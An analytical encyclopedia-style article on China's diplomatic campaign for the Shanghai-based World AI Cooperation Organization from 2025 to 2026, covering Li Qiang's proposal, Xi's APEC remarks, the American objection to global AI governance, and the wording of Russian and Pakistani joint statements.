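# Xi Jinping's diplomacy for the World AI Cooperation Organization, 2025–2026

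## The proposal of July 2025 and the Global Governance Initiative

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. Its stated purpose is to promote international cooperation on artificial intelligence (AI) and on the rules that govern it. China proposed the organization on 26 July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed the founding agreement, and President Xi Jinping hailed the new organization at a conference in Shanghai the next day, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. By 10 November 2026, WAICO had 38 founding members, meaning countries that had signed the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). China's legislature ratified the agreement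 on 6 November, giving the country's formal consent to be bound by it, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported. China was the first founding member to ratify. WAICO was then still preparing to become fully operational.

The WAICO proposal came between two Chinese initiatives with confusingly similar names. Xi put forward the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles for governing AI internationally, in October 2023, 21 months before the proposal. The Global Governance Initiative followed in September 2025, five weeks after the proposal. It is a programme for reforming international institutions in general, and only a few lines of its founding paper concern AI. Chinese officials have since tied WAICO to both initiatives.

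### The 2023 initiative and the 2024 resolution

The 2023 *Global AI Governance Initiative*, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, presents AI governance as a task common to all countries. It calls on governments to give equal weight to development and security and to build consensus through dialogue. The summary in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, highlights equal rights in AI development and support for developing countries. Both themes return in the 2025 proposal. When Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu explained WAICO in Shanghai, he began with the 2023 initiative and called it a "blueprint" for global AI governance.

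The proposal also draws on a resolution on AI capacity building that China sponsored at the United Nations and the General Assembly adopted by consensus in 2024. Capacity building here means training, equipment and advice that help a country develop and use AI. A General Assembly resolution of this kind is a recommendation that does not bind governments and brings no staff or budget of its own. China also issued an action plan on AI capacity building that year. Ma (2025), *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, describes WAICO as the platform through which China would continue to promote the resolution and the plan. The link between the resolution and the proposal is fairly direct, since China had won agreement at the UN on an aim and a year later proposed an organization that could work on it.

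### What China proposed on 26 July 2025

Premier Li Qiang, the head of China's government, made the proposal at the opening of the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai. According to Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework* (2025), Li wanted a global framework and rules with broad consensus to take shape soon, and said China was willing to offer "more Chinese solutions". He also complained that governance was fragmented (Reuters, 2025). *Global Solidarity in the AI Era* (2025), a note by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, lists Li's three suggestions: wider access to the benefits of AI, more cooperation on innovation and stronger joint governance.

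Three days earlier, the Trump administration had released a plan to expand American AI exports to allies. Reuters saw the proposal as China's attempt to present itself as an alternative to the United States. Li did not name the United States, but Reuters thought parts of his speech alluded to American efforts to hold back Chinese AI.

The detail came in the afternoon, from Ma. He set WAICO three goals, which match Li's three suggestions in a different order:

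- On innovation, WAICO would connect "supply with demand" and break down barriers to the movement of production factors across borders, a Chinese policy term for inputs such as capital, data and technology.
- On development, it would help countries of the Global South, the term Chinese leaders use for developing countries as a group, to build capacity and an AI industry of their own.
- On governance, it would coordinate countries' development strategies, rules and technical standards, and gradually form a global framework with broad agreement.

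The third goal is much more ambitious than the other two. Arranging training and introducing buyers to sellers requires little authority, but producing global standards requires governments to accept them, including governments that already have their own rules. Ma addressed this by promising full respect for each country's differing policies, which leaves open what would happen when those differences prevent agreement on a standard.

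Ma also called WAICO "an important international public good". In Chinese diplomatic language, the phrase means something a country provides for the benefit of all. Economists use "public good" more narrowly, for goods that nobody can be excluded from using and that one person's use does not diminish for others. A membership organization does not necessarily meet that definition, since it can reserve its services for members.

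Ma explained the choice of Shanghai by saying that China, and Shanghai especially, had a first-mover advantage in AI that the organization could use to build consensus and practical cooperation. China was still only "tentatively considering" the city, according to Xinhua's *Chinese government proposes creation of global AI cooperation organization* (2025), which relies on unnamed "sources involved in the matter" and follows Ma's wording closely.

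Ma invited all countries that were "sincere and willing" to join the preparatory work, but that phrase is not a criterion for membership. Neither he nor Xinhua's sources mentioned voting, a secretariat, a budget, members' contributions or any power to make binding rules. In *总部考虑设在上海* ("Headquarters may be in Shanghai"), a review of foreign coverage for a Chinese news site, Wang and Wen (2025) noted that China had not disclosed the details or date of the organization's creation. China said it would discuss the arrangements with countries that wanted to join. This was consistent with its stated preference for consultation, and it also left governments with very little to object to in July 2025.

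Ma was more definite that the UN would remain the "main channel" of AI governance and that WAICO would complement the work of the UN and its agencies. The Chinese text in China Daily's vocabulary column *每日一词* (2025) uses the phrase 有益补充, a "useful supplement".

China released a second document the same day, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). The plan is separate from WAICO's programme, and none of its 13 points names WAICO. The second point comes closest, with a general remark about the need for "various international platforms" for scientific and technological cooperation. Several of the plan's tasks still overlap with Ma's goals. Under capacity building, it lists joint laboratories, training programmes, shared datasets, events to match supply with demand in the AI industry, and platforms for countries to recognise each other's safety assessments.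 Its safety section covers risk testing, emergency response and the sharing of information about threats, all of which Ma's outline of WAICO barely addressed.

The plan differs from Ma's outline on who should govern AI. For technical standards, the ministry pointed to existing bodies, namely the International Telecommunication Union, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. For global discussion, it backed two new UN mechanisms, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Ma, however, wanted WAICO to help form a global framework with its own "standards and norm". The two approaches can coexist if WAICO only coordinates national positions and passes them on, but the documents China published that day do not establish whether WAICO would be limited to that role.

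### The Global Governance Initiative and its five principles

Five weeks later, on 1 September 2025, Xi announced a much broader programme, the Global Governance Initiative. He presented it to members and guest countries at the Tianjin summit of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization (SCO), a Eurasian political and security body whose members include China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Iran and Central Asian states. Beijing Review (2025), a Chinese state magazine, summed up the initiative in five principles: sovereign equality, the international rule of law, multilateralism, a people-centred approach and real actions.

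The *Concept Paper on the Global Governance Initiative* (2025), which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs released the same day, explains the reasoning. The ministry found three deficiencies in existing institutions: the Global South has too little representation, the UN's authority is eroding, and agreed goals go unmet. AI comes up twice, as one of the "new frontiers" (with cyberspace and outer space) where the ministry saw gaps in governance, and in a list of priority areas that also includes the reform of international finance, climate change and trade. The paper does not mention WAICO, although Li had proposed it only weeks before and it would have been an obvious example of filling such a gap.

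The ministry defined sovereign equality, one of the five principles, as the right of every country to take part in global governance, make decisions and benefit as an equal, whatever its size or wealth. In line with this principle, Ma promised in July that WAICO would treat its members as equals and let each pursue AI according to its own conditions. But equality in decisions depends on voting rules and on who pays, and he left both subjects for later. Equality is a more pressing question than usual for WAICO because China, its proposer and host, has a far larger AI industry than most of its likely members.

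Under the principle of the rule of law, rules for new fields must be made through extensive consensus. A treaty-based organization open to all countries is a reasonable way to do that. But the 38 founding members of November 2026 are about a fifth of the UN's 193 member states, so agreement among them would fall well short of the consensus the ministry had in mind, unless many other countries later accepted the results.

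WAICO fits the Global Governance Initiative least comfortably on multilateralism. In the ministry's account, the UN is the core platform, other global and regional institutions play a constructive part, and countries avoid exclusionary arrangements. An organization that welcomes everyone and supports the UN meets those terms. But the ministry also gives an assurance in its concept paper that reform does not mean "to create another framework outside the current international system", and WAICO is a new organization. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as "independent" under its founding agreement, though it follows the purposes of the UN Charter. China would presumably argue that an institution can be separate from the UN and still belong to the UN-centred system, as many do. That argument is persuasive for training and joint projects,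 but weaker for global rules and standards, where WAICO would be working on the same questions as the UN's own dialogue.

Under a people-centred approach, ordinary people are the "fundamental actors" in governance and their well-being is its aim. Training and cheaper access to AI could serve that aim, but the principle is so loose that almost any development project satisfies it. The proposal hardly treats people as actors. Ma invited countries to prepare the organization but gave researchers, companies and citizens' groups no role in it, whereas the Action Plan devotes a whole point to involving them.

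WAICO fits the last principle best, at least on paper. The ministry wanted governance that solves real problems, and an organization for capacity building meets a need many governments have. The ministry also asked developed countries to supply more resources and public goods. China describes itself in the concept paper as the biggest developing country, so that duty falls on others, and whatever China gives WAICO is voluntary.

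### The SCO statement on AI

The separate statement on AI that leaders adopted at the Tianjin summit on 1 September does not name WAICO, although the summit was an early chance for China to have friendly governments endorse the organization in writing. The statement commits members to "support the central role of the United Nations in AI decision-making", with due regard to national priorities and domestic rules. This English wording comes from the translation in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. The official Russian text, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation's *Заявление Совета глав государств* ("Statement of the Council of Heads of State"), reads "поддерживать центральную роль ООН в принятии решений по вопросам ИИ".

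The leaders welcomed by name the UN resolution that China had sponsored, a group of friends of AI capacity building and a conference called AI Journey. They did not name WAICO, which could at most fall under the "other initiatives" of member states that they also welcomed. They agreed to strengthen the coordination of development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Ma had given WAICO this task in nearly the same words in July, but in the SCO statement the leaders assigned it to a dialogue mechanism on AI among partners.

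Nine states endorsed that text, but India did not. ANI (2025), an Indian news agency, counted ten SCO members and reported that India did join the summit's general Tianjin Declaration. The AI passage of that declaration affirms the equal right of all countries to develop and use AI and takes note of a proposed SCO mechanism for AI cooperation. It does not mention WAICO either. The omission need not mean opposition, since Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Russia endorsed the statement and signed the WAICO agreement ten months later. There may have been too little to endorse in September 2025, when no draft treaty was public.

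### Who connects WAICO with the Global Governance Initiative

Chinese diplomats first discussed WAICO alongside Xi's Global Governance Initiative at the UN. On 25 September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu spoke in New York at the launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's summary, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (2025), he applied each of the Global Governance Initiative's five principles to AI. Under the rule of law, for instance, he opposed using AI to maintain hegemony. He then turned to WAICO as a separate Chinese initiative and hoped that it and the UN dialogue would promote each other. In the summary, he does not describe WAICO as a way of carrying out the Global Governance Initiative.

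The day after the signing, a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian about WAICO's significance and its relation to the UN. Lin called WAICO "yet another example" of China's efforts to implement the Global Governance Initiative (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*, 2026). That description can apply to the negotiations after September 2025, but not to the July 2025 proposal, which predates the initiative.

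The ministry had also linked another China-based organization to the Global Governance Initiative. In October 2025, after the inauguration of the International Organization for Mediation in Hong Kong, spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that its vision had "a lot in common" with the initiative, Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to join IOMed* reported. Foreign Minister Wang Yi came close to making the same link for WAICO in June 2026. *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body* (Zhao, 2026) reported that he discussed preparations for WAICO at the launch of a white paper on global governance.

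Xi did not name the Global Governance Initiative in his remarks on WAICO at the Asia-Pacific summit in Gyeongju, South Korea, on 1 November 2025, or in his Shanghai speech of July 2026. In Shanghai he presented the organization as China's answer to "the call of the Global South", a phrase that Ma and Xinhua's sources had used from the start. Xinhua quoted UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who spoke at the same event, as calling WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative, which deals only with AI.

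## Xi's appeal at the APEC summit in Gyeongju, November 2025

For the first three months, Xi left the public promotion of WAICO to Li and Ma. He took it up himself on 1 November 2025 in Gyeongju, South Korea, at the 32nd leaders' meeting of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies. Reuters' *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at APEC* (2025) described his comments as "the first by the Chinese leader" on the initiative. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) claimed only that China's top leader had not formally raised the plan at a multilateral leaders' summit before. Fudan's claim is safer because Xi meets many foreign leaders and governments publish only part of what they discuss.

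APEC was a harder audience than the SCO because its members include the United States, Japan, Canada and Australia. APEC calls its members "economies" rather than countries because Hong Kong and Taiwan are among them. Neither is likely to sign a treaty with China as a separate state, so Xi could hope to recruit at most 18 of the other 20 members.

### The session on 1 November

Xi spoke in the second session of the summit, on "Preparing a Future-Ready Asia-Pacific". The session began at 10 a.m. and lasted about two and a half hours, according to *Prime Minister TAKAICHI’s Attendance at the APEC Leaders’ Meeting 2025 Session II* (2025), from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired the session and asked the leaders to discuss how AI, demographic change and the cultural industries could become sources of growth. The other speakers included Prime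 Ministers Takaichi Sanae of Japan and Lawrence Wong of Singapore.

Donald Trump met Xi in South Korea on 30 October, agreed to a one-year deal to roll back some trade and technology controls, and flew home before the summit opened. Reuters journalists Park and Lee reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attended the session in his place. Xi therefore promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization in front of a senior American official, though not one responsible for AI policy.

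### What Xi said about AI

Xi made three proposals to the other leaders, on digital technology, green growth and inclusive development. *Jointly Forging a Sustainable and Brighter Future* (Xi, 2025) covers AI under digital technology, in a paragraph of four sentences, only one of which concerns WAICO.

He began by saying that AI is very important for the future and should serve people in all countries and regions. He then called for its "sound and orderly development", while ensuring that it is "beneficial, safe and fair". The official English is a little firmer than the Chinese, in which Xi spoke of moving AI in a beneficial, safe and fair direction (朝着有益、安全、公平方向). He did not define the three adjectives. The Chinese word for "safe", 安全, also means "secure", so it can cover attacks as well as accidents. The best guide to "fair" is probably Ma's speech to the UN Security Council on 24 September.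 In the automatic transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), Ma asks for a fair and non-discriminatory environment for technology and in the same sentence opposes "decoupling" and the cutting of supply chains. Fairness in this sense has much to do with American export controls.

Xi turned to WAICO in the next sentence. In the English text, he reminded the leaders that China "has proposed" the organization, which is accurate, since Li had proposed it in July. The Chinese verb (倡议) has no tense and can equally mean "China proposes", which may be why several news agencies reported the proposal as if Xi had made it that day.

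Xi then described WAICO as an organization "which we hope will provide the international community with public goods on AI". He gave no examples. In the English version, WAICO would provide these goods, but the subject of the Chinese sentence is China, so it could also mean that China hopes to provide them itself through cooperation. The difference matters to governments considering joining, because members would have some say over what WAICO provides, while China would design any goods it provided itself.

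Xi said the organization would work through cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technological standards. Ma's third goal from July covered the same subjects. Xi did not mention Ma's other two goals, matching supply with demand and helping the Global South. The Chinese list ends with 等 ("and so on"), which the translators dropped, so Xi may not have meant the list to be complete. Still, he chose to name the governance tasks to an audience that included the governments least likely to hand them to a new body in Shanghai.

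In the last sentence, Xi offered that China was "ready to work with all APEC members" to improve the public's AI literacy and narrow the digital and AI divide in the region. He did not tie this offer to WAICO, so an economy could accept training from China without joining the organization.

China's foreign ministry published a shorter account the same day, *President Xi Jinping Continues to Attend the 32nd APEC Economic Leaders’ Meeting* (2025). It keeps the offer to APEC members intact but says only that China "has proposed" WAICO "to provide the international community with public goods on AI", omitting the phrase "we hope" and the whole list of strategies, rules and standards. The ministry shortened the rest of the speech in much the same way, so there is no reason to suspect that it was hiding anything. But anyone who relied on this account would have taken WAICO for a kind of aid programme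 and missed its role in governance.

### The headlines

Journalists mostly overstated WAICO's proposed role. Reuters described "a global body to govern artificial intelligence" and reported that WAICO "could set governance rules". Firstpost went further with the title *At APEC summit, Xi calls for global AI regulator*. Hairsine (2025), in *APEC summit adopts declarations on AI and demographic change*, kept closer to the text by describing a global organization "to cooperate on" AI, although she placed the proposal in Xi's closing speech instead of the morning session.

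Xi included governance rules among WAICO's subjects and described a place where governments would work on rules together. He mentioned no power to make binding rules, inspect companies or punish violations, so it is wrong to call WAICO a "regulator". Calling it "a global body to govern AI" is only half right, because governing normally means having authority over someone.

Xi described his plan for WAICO to 20 other delegations and presumably wanted their support, but he did not ask them to join, endorse or fund it. The only thing he offered to do with them as a group was the work on literacy and the digital divide. Digital Watch's *Xi Jinping calls for stronger AI and green cooperation across Asia Pacific* combined this work with the WAICO plan, describing an organization that would "set standards and ensure regional access". Asia Business Daily's *Xi Jinping*, a South Korean report, led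 with the digital divide, which is arguably the better summary of what Xi wanted from the other delegations.

### What the leaders adopted

The leaders adopted two texts that deal with AI on the same day, and neither mentions WAICO.

In the Gyeongju Declaration, the summit's general statement, APEC leaders recognised that AI could "fundamentally reshape economies worldwide" and called for continued efforts on its security, accessibility, trustworthiness and reliability (APEC, 2025). They encouraged economies to explore "collaborative approaches" that would let everyone take part in an AI-driven economy. They also noted AI's potential uses in customs procedures, the creative industries, energy and health care. Their remarks on trade did not mention the World Trade Organization, which they had named a year earlier.

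The other text is the APEC AI Initiative, a programme for 2026 to 2030 that the leaders endorsed in the declaration. APEC (2025) set three goals in it:

- To help economies adopt AI, members will exchange policies and carry out voluntary reviews of how ready they are.
- To build skills, they will train officials, workers and small businesses, and support basic digital literacy among the public.
- To attract investment in infrastructure, governments and companies will discuss how to finance data centres, networks and power supply.

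APEC working groups are to review progress every year, with a final review in 2030. The verbs are mild throughout ("encourage", "promote", "explore"), and the leaders acknowledged that members take "different approaches to their respective AI policies".

Xi's offer to APEC fits this programme well, since both cover literacy, training and the digital divide. But his sentence on WAICO has almost no counterpart in the adopted texts. The word "governance" appears in neither text, and the leaders encouraged cooperation on standards only in their general paragraph on trade procedures. Reuters reported at the end of the summit that the adopted texts contained "no mention of AI regulations".

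In the AI Initiative, the leaders acknowledged South Korea's decision to set up an Asia-Pacific AI Center for training, innovation and information sharing, and specified that Korea would fund and run it alone. They also acknowledged "similar initiatives and efforts of other economies" and said that the programme complements the work of "appropriate specialized international organizations". China could claim that either phrase covers WAICO, but any other government could claim the same for its own project.

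WAICO's absence from the text reveals much less about members' views than its inclusion would have. APEC's *How we work* explains that the forum operates by consensus, gives equal weight to the views of all members and makes only non-binding decisions. A single determined member can therefore keep a phrase out of the text, whereas including WAICO would have meant that all 21 economies, including the United States, could at least accept the mention. One government may have objected, or fifteen. China may never have asked for a mention, or officials may have largely settled the AI Initiative before Xi spoke. Lee had told the Security Council in September that South Korea was already working for the initiative's adoption.

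The absence of AI governance is more telling. In the same September speech, Lee warned that if AI brought about humanity's downfall, the likely reason would be a failure to establish common global norms. Five weeks later, he chaired a summit that adopted a five-year AI programme without any such norms. Lee was evidently interested in the subject, so it is more likely that the members could not agree on it, or that nobody thought it worth trying. The declaration was difficult to negotiate even without it, and negotiators finished the text "at the eleventh hour", according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *APEC Declaration Hints at a Changing Indo-Pacific*.

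### The American objection and China's answer

The United States had declared its opposition to centralised international control of AI before the summit. On 24 September, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House's science and technology office, told the Security Council: "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". Axios (2025) continues the quotation with "and global governance of AI", while the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General* has "in global governance of AI". On the UN's version, Kratsios might still have accepted a looser form of global governance. He ruled that out at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, when he said that the United States totally rejected "global governance of AI", as AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported.

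Kratsios told the Security Council that too much regulation holds back innovation, and that it concentrates power, raising the danger that governments will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He favoured cooperation between sovereign states and the spread of American technology through trade.

Kratsios had made the commercial side of this argument to APEC members in August, at a meeting of their digital and AI ministers in Incheon. In *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting* (Kratsios 2025), he gave them a choice between "the European model of fear and overregulation" and a deal with the United States for American chips, data storage, cloud services, models and applications, which Washington could back with loans, guarantees and technical assistance. He promised buyers control over their own data and praised "sovereignty and independence, not global governance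 and technocratic control". Early in 2026 the United States added a $20 million fund to help APEC economies adopt American AI, according to StratNews Global.

The objection to global governance applies to WAICO, which is meant to work on common rules, but the objection to centralised control does not fit well because governments would be free to ignore the organization Xi described. Washington's July 2025 order on AI exports also aims at worldwide adoption of American "technologies, standards, and governance models", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Both governments thus hope to shape how other countries govern AI, the United States by selling them its systems and China by founding an organization. The American position does not exclude talks with Beijing. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*,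 reported that the two countries were discussing AI guardrails directly in May 2026.

China came closest to answering the American objection at the same Security Council meeting, although Ma spoke immediately before Kratsios and so was not replying to him. Ma said that China supported a central role for the UN and wanted rules and standards based on broad consensus. He listed the proposed AI organization among China's contributions and promised developing countries 200 training programmes on AI and the digital economy. He also criticized "erecting high fences around a small yard", a phrase that echoes how the previous US administration described its technology controls. He argued that the United States restricts access to AI while China widens it. This is a serious point about trade, but it does not address the American worry about who would write the rules and what governments would do with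 them. In Gyeongju, Xi mentioned neither the United States nor its objection.

### Reactions in the region and among analysts

Other leaders in the session promoted their own plans. Wong called the APEC AI Initiative "another step in the right direction" and said APEC could lead on skills, trust in AI and open data flows. For standards, he pointed to Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, whose more than 170 members include Google and OpenAI. The full speech, which Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in *Prime Minister and Minister for Finance Lawrence Wong's Visit to Gyeongju* (2025), does not mention WAICO. Takaichi promoted the Hiroshima AI Process, a governance effort that Japan began with the other G7 countries in 2023 and more than 50 countries and regions have endorsed. The Prime Minister's Office of Japan records no discussion of WAICO in its summary of the session, but the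 summary only outlines the other leaders' remarks.

Fudan University wrote that Xi's initiative drew "a positive response from the international community", but named no government that had responded positively. The response in Gyeongju looks more like polite indifference. Singapore and Japan already had standing in AI governance and little obvious need for a new organization in Shanghai. The poorer APEC members had the most to gain from training and equipment, but Xi's offer on literacy and the digital divide was available to them without WAICO.

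Analysts who spoke to Reuters at the summit focused more on the contest between China and the United States. Li Xing, a professor at the Guangdong Institute for International Strategies, said China was "clearly taking advantage of Trump's absence" to engage countries worried about an American retreat. Heo Yoon, a trade specialist at Sogang University in Seoul, doubted that this would get China very far, saying that few countries believed in a new trade order without the United States. Heo was talking about trade, but his doubt could also apply to AI, because many APEC economies depend on American chips and cloud services.

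The strongest endorsement came from the scientific journal Nature. Its editorial *China is leading the world on AI governance* (2025) argued that a body to coordinate AI regulation was in every country's interest and that governments "should get on board". It cited safety, since AI models are powerful but have an incomplete grasp of the world and can fail in ways nobody predicts. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and politics, was sceptical. It understood why scientists were tempted to look to China while the Trump administration was turning away from global governance, but spoke only of China's "apparent resolve". Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2025), in *China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression*, warned that China was exporting its own model of AI governance and that democracies risked letting others define the future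 of speech.

Both sides of this argument assume a more powerful organization than the one Xi outlined. Nature's editors wanted a body that would reduce the dangers of AI, but Xi referred to safety with only one adjective and did not connect it with WAICO's tasks. The fear for free expression is reasonable given how China censors AI at home, but WAICO could spread such rules only if its members agreed to adopt them. Nature's *China wants to lead the world on AI regulation* reports that supporters of a binding AI treaty compare it to the international regimes for nuclear power and aviation. Those regimes rely on detailed technical rules and on inspections or audits of the states that accept them, neither of which Xi proposed in Gyeongju.

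## Bilateral and multilateral statements before the founding, November 2025 to July 2026

After Gyeongju, China still needed other governments to back WAICO in writing. Russia and Pakistan did so in joint statements with China, issued six days apart in May 2026. The passages on WAICO did not commit either country to joining, but both signed the founding agreement on 16 July.

### How much each verb commits a government to

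Governments negotiate joint statements closely, and their choice of verb is a rough guide to how far each was willing to go. Four verbs matter here, in rising order of commitment:

| Wording | What the government commits itself to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "takes note of" | Nothing beyond acknowledging that the proposal exists | SCO leaders on a proposed AI cooperation mechanism, September 2025 |
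| "welcomes" | Approval, with no promise to act | Russia on WAICO, 20 May 2026 |
| "supports" | Political backing, which partners can expect to last | Pakistan on WAICO, 26 May 2026 |
| "will join" | Membership, once there is a treaty to sign | Neither Russia nor Pakistan in their passages on WAICO |

Only the weakest of the four verbs, "takes note of", has an agreed meaning. The UN General Assembly decided in 2001 that it expresses neither approval nor disapproval. The meanings of the other three rest on diplomatic habit, and none of the four creates a legal duty to join.

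The timing of a statement also affects its weight. Kazakhstan's presidential press service announced President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev's support on 11 August 2025 (Xinhua, *Kazakh president voices support for China's global AI cooperation initiative*, 2025). Tokayev repeated it on 1 September at a meeting of Kazakh and Chinese business leaders (Usmanova, *Kazakhstan backs China's push for global AI cooperation organization*, 2025). "Supports" is a stronger verb than Russia's "welcomes" nine months later, but it was easy for Tokayev to back an idea that had no published rules, budget or membership terms.

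### Russia "welcomes" the proposal

Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin signed their joint statement in Beijing on 20 May 2026, during Putin's 25th visit to China by the count in *President Xi Jinping and Russian President Vladimir Putin Meet the Press* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The statement runs to more than 11,700 words and mentions WAICO in only one sentence. *China and Russia agree joint statement on Further Strengthening Comprehensive Strategic Cooperation*, published by Friends of Socialist China, a website sympathetic to Beijing, gives an unofficial English translation of that sentence: "Russia welcomes China's initiative to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization."

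Russia alone is the subject of that sentence, but the rest of the passage on AI gives the shared positions of "the two sides." They support more international cooperation on AI, plan to work together on its military uses, including in the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, and want to coordinate their positions on AI in international organizations. WAICO could become one of those organizations, but the two presidents did not say so.

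Russia offered WAICO neither support nor a promise to act, but it offered both elsewhere in the statement. It "supports" Xi's Global Governance Initiative and his Global Development Initiative, and promises to keep taking part in the group of countries that promotes the second. It "fully supports" China's hosting of the 2026 APEC meetings. China was equally selective in its wording. It "welcomes" a Russian plan for a grain exchange among the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies, but "welcomes and supports" Russia's bid to host APEC in 2035.

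The contrast between "welcomes" and "supports" recurs across unrelated subjects, which suggests that the drafters chose the verbs deliberately, though the translation is rough in places and a single word is weak evidence. Russia may have held back because an organization can bring contributions and obligations, while supporting a set of principles requires neither. It may also have been waiting for the final text of the agreement. Russia signed eight weeks later.

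The placement of this sentence is awkward for China, because Chinese officials had presented WAICO as open to everyone. Just before it, Xi and Putin oppose "some countries using artificial intelligence as a geopolitical tool" to maintain their hegemony. They name no country there, but elsewhere in the statement they criticize the United States by name over missile defence and nuclear arms control. A government that wanted to stay out of the rivalry between Washington and Beijing would have found little reassurance in this passage.

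### Pakistan "supports" it

Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif of Pakistan visited China from 23 to 26 May at the invitation of Premier Li Qiang. Li held the formal talks, and Xi also met Sharif. The visit marked 75 years of diplomatic relations between the two countries. In the Governments of China and Pakistan's *Joint Statement* (2026), WAICO has a numbered paragraph of its own, the thirteenth of 18. It consists of one sentence with three parts:

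- Pakistan "supports China's initiative of establishing" WAICO.
- It gives a reason, that the organization is "a concrete step" towards developing AI "for good and for all".
- It "will work with China to advance global governance and international cooperation" on AI.

In the third part, Pakistan promises only to cooperate on AI in general, which it could have done at the UN or through bilateral projects without joining WAICO. The reason in the second part uses the Chinese wording "for good and for all," which Xi and Putin had used six days earlier and Chinese accounts of WAICO used again in June. Pakistan did not mention any need of its own that the organization would meet.

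Pakistan "supports" WAICO, which is stronger than Russia's "welcomes", though perhaps by less than it appears. In the same document, Pakistan also "supports" all four of Xi's global initiatives, and on Taiwan it "firmly supports" China's efforts at reunification. Judging by this wording, Pakistan gave WAICO the same backing it ordinarily gives Chinese diplomacy.

The practical benefits are in a different paragraph, where China and Pakistan agree to explore cooperation on AI, among many other fields, and to expand training. China confirms a plan for 3,000 training places of all kinds between 2025 and 2029, and Pakistan praises the plan for giving people "both fish and fishing skills". None of this depends on WAICO, so Pakistan already had a bilateral route to capacity building, one of the main benefits the organization advertised.

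Pakistan's foreign ministry also released the statement, as The Express Tribune's *Pakistan, China reach 'new broad consensus' on strengthening strategic partnership* (2026) shows, so both governments publicly endorsed it. TRT World's headline, *Pakistan endorses China's global AI governance initiative during Sharif's Beijing visit* (2026), is easy to misread as referring to Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which the joint statement does not mention.

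Xi could be more direct when an organization already existed. On 12 May he told President Emomali Rahmon of Tajikistan that China welcomed his country to join the International Organization for Mediation in Hong Kong, according to RTHK (2026), Hong Kong's public broadcaster. The Tajik news agency Asia-Plus (2026) reported that Rahmon noted the significance of the proposal for that body, a courteous reply but well short of acceptance. The comparison suggests a reason why Russia and Pakistan did not write "will join" about WAICO. No country had signed its agreement in May 2026, so such a promise would have committed them to an organization that did not yet exist.

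### The summit with Trump

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, a few days before Putin. AI was a major focus, according to *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), an analysis by Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance. Xi and Trump agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University.

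Trump and Xi issued no joint communiqué, as Digital Watch's *Russia–China Summit signals deepening cooperation across AI, industry, and digital economy* (2026) noted when comparing Trump's visit with Putin's. There was therefore no agreed text in which the United States could have welcomed, noted or refused to mention WAICO. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said during the visit that the two countries could have "wholesome discussions" on AI because the United States was in the lead.

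The new dialogue also makes WAICO a less likely place to negotiate limits on the most powerful models, at least while the United States stays outside it. The United States and China have the most advanced AI industries, and their governments chose to talk about AI directly. WAICO could still be useful, since two governments cannot train officials everywhere or settle standards for everyone else.

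In late 2025 the United States launched its own partnership, Pax Silica, a framework for cooperation on AI supply chains. The signatories include Japan, the United Kingdom, Australia, the Philippines, Israel and India, according to Fortune (2026). George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told the magazine that WAICO could be seen as China's answer to Pax Silica. This cannot explain the original proposal, which China made months before Pax Silica began. It more plausibly explains why China pressed ahead in 2026. The two projects also differ in kind. Pax Silica concerns the supply of goods such as chips and minerals among selected partners, while China invited every country to join WAICO, whose main business is rules and training.

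### The UN, the G20 and BRICS

China also kept working through larger forums. On 5 May, the Chinese and Zambian ambassadors to the UN, Fu Cong and Chola Milambo, chaired a meeting in New York of the Group of Friends on AI capacity building. More than 120 representatives attended, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation* (2026). A group of friends is an informal circle of governments with a shared interest. It needs no treaty, so countries could work with China on AI training at the UN with much less commitment than joining a new organization would require.

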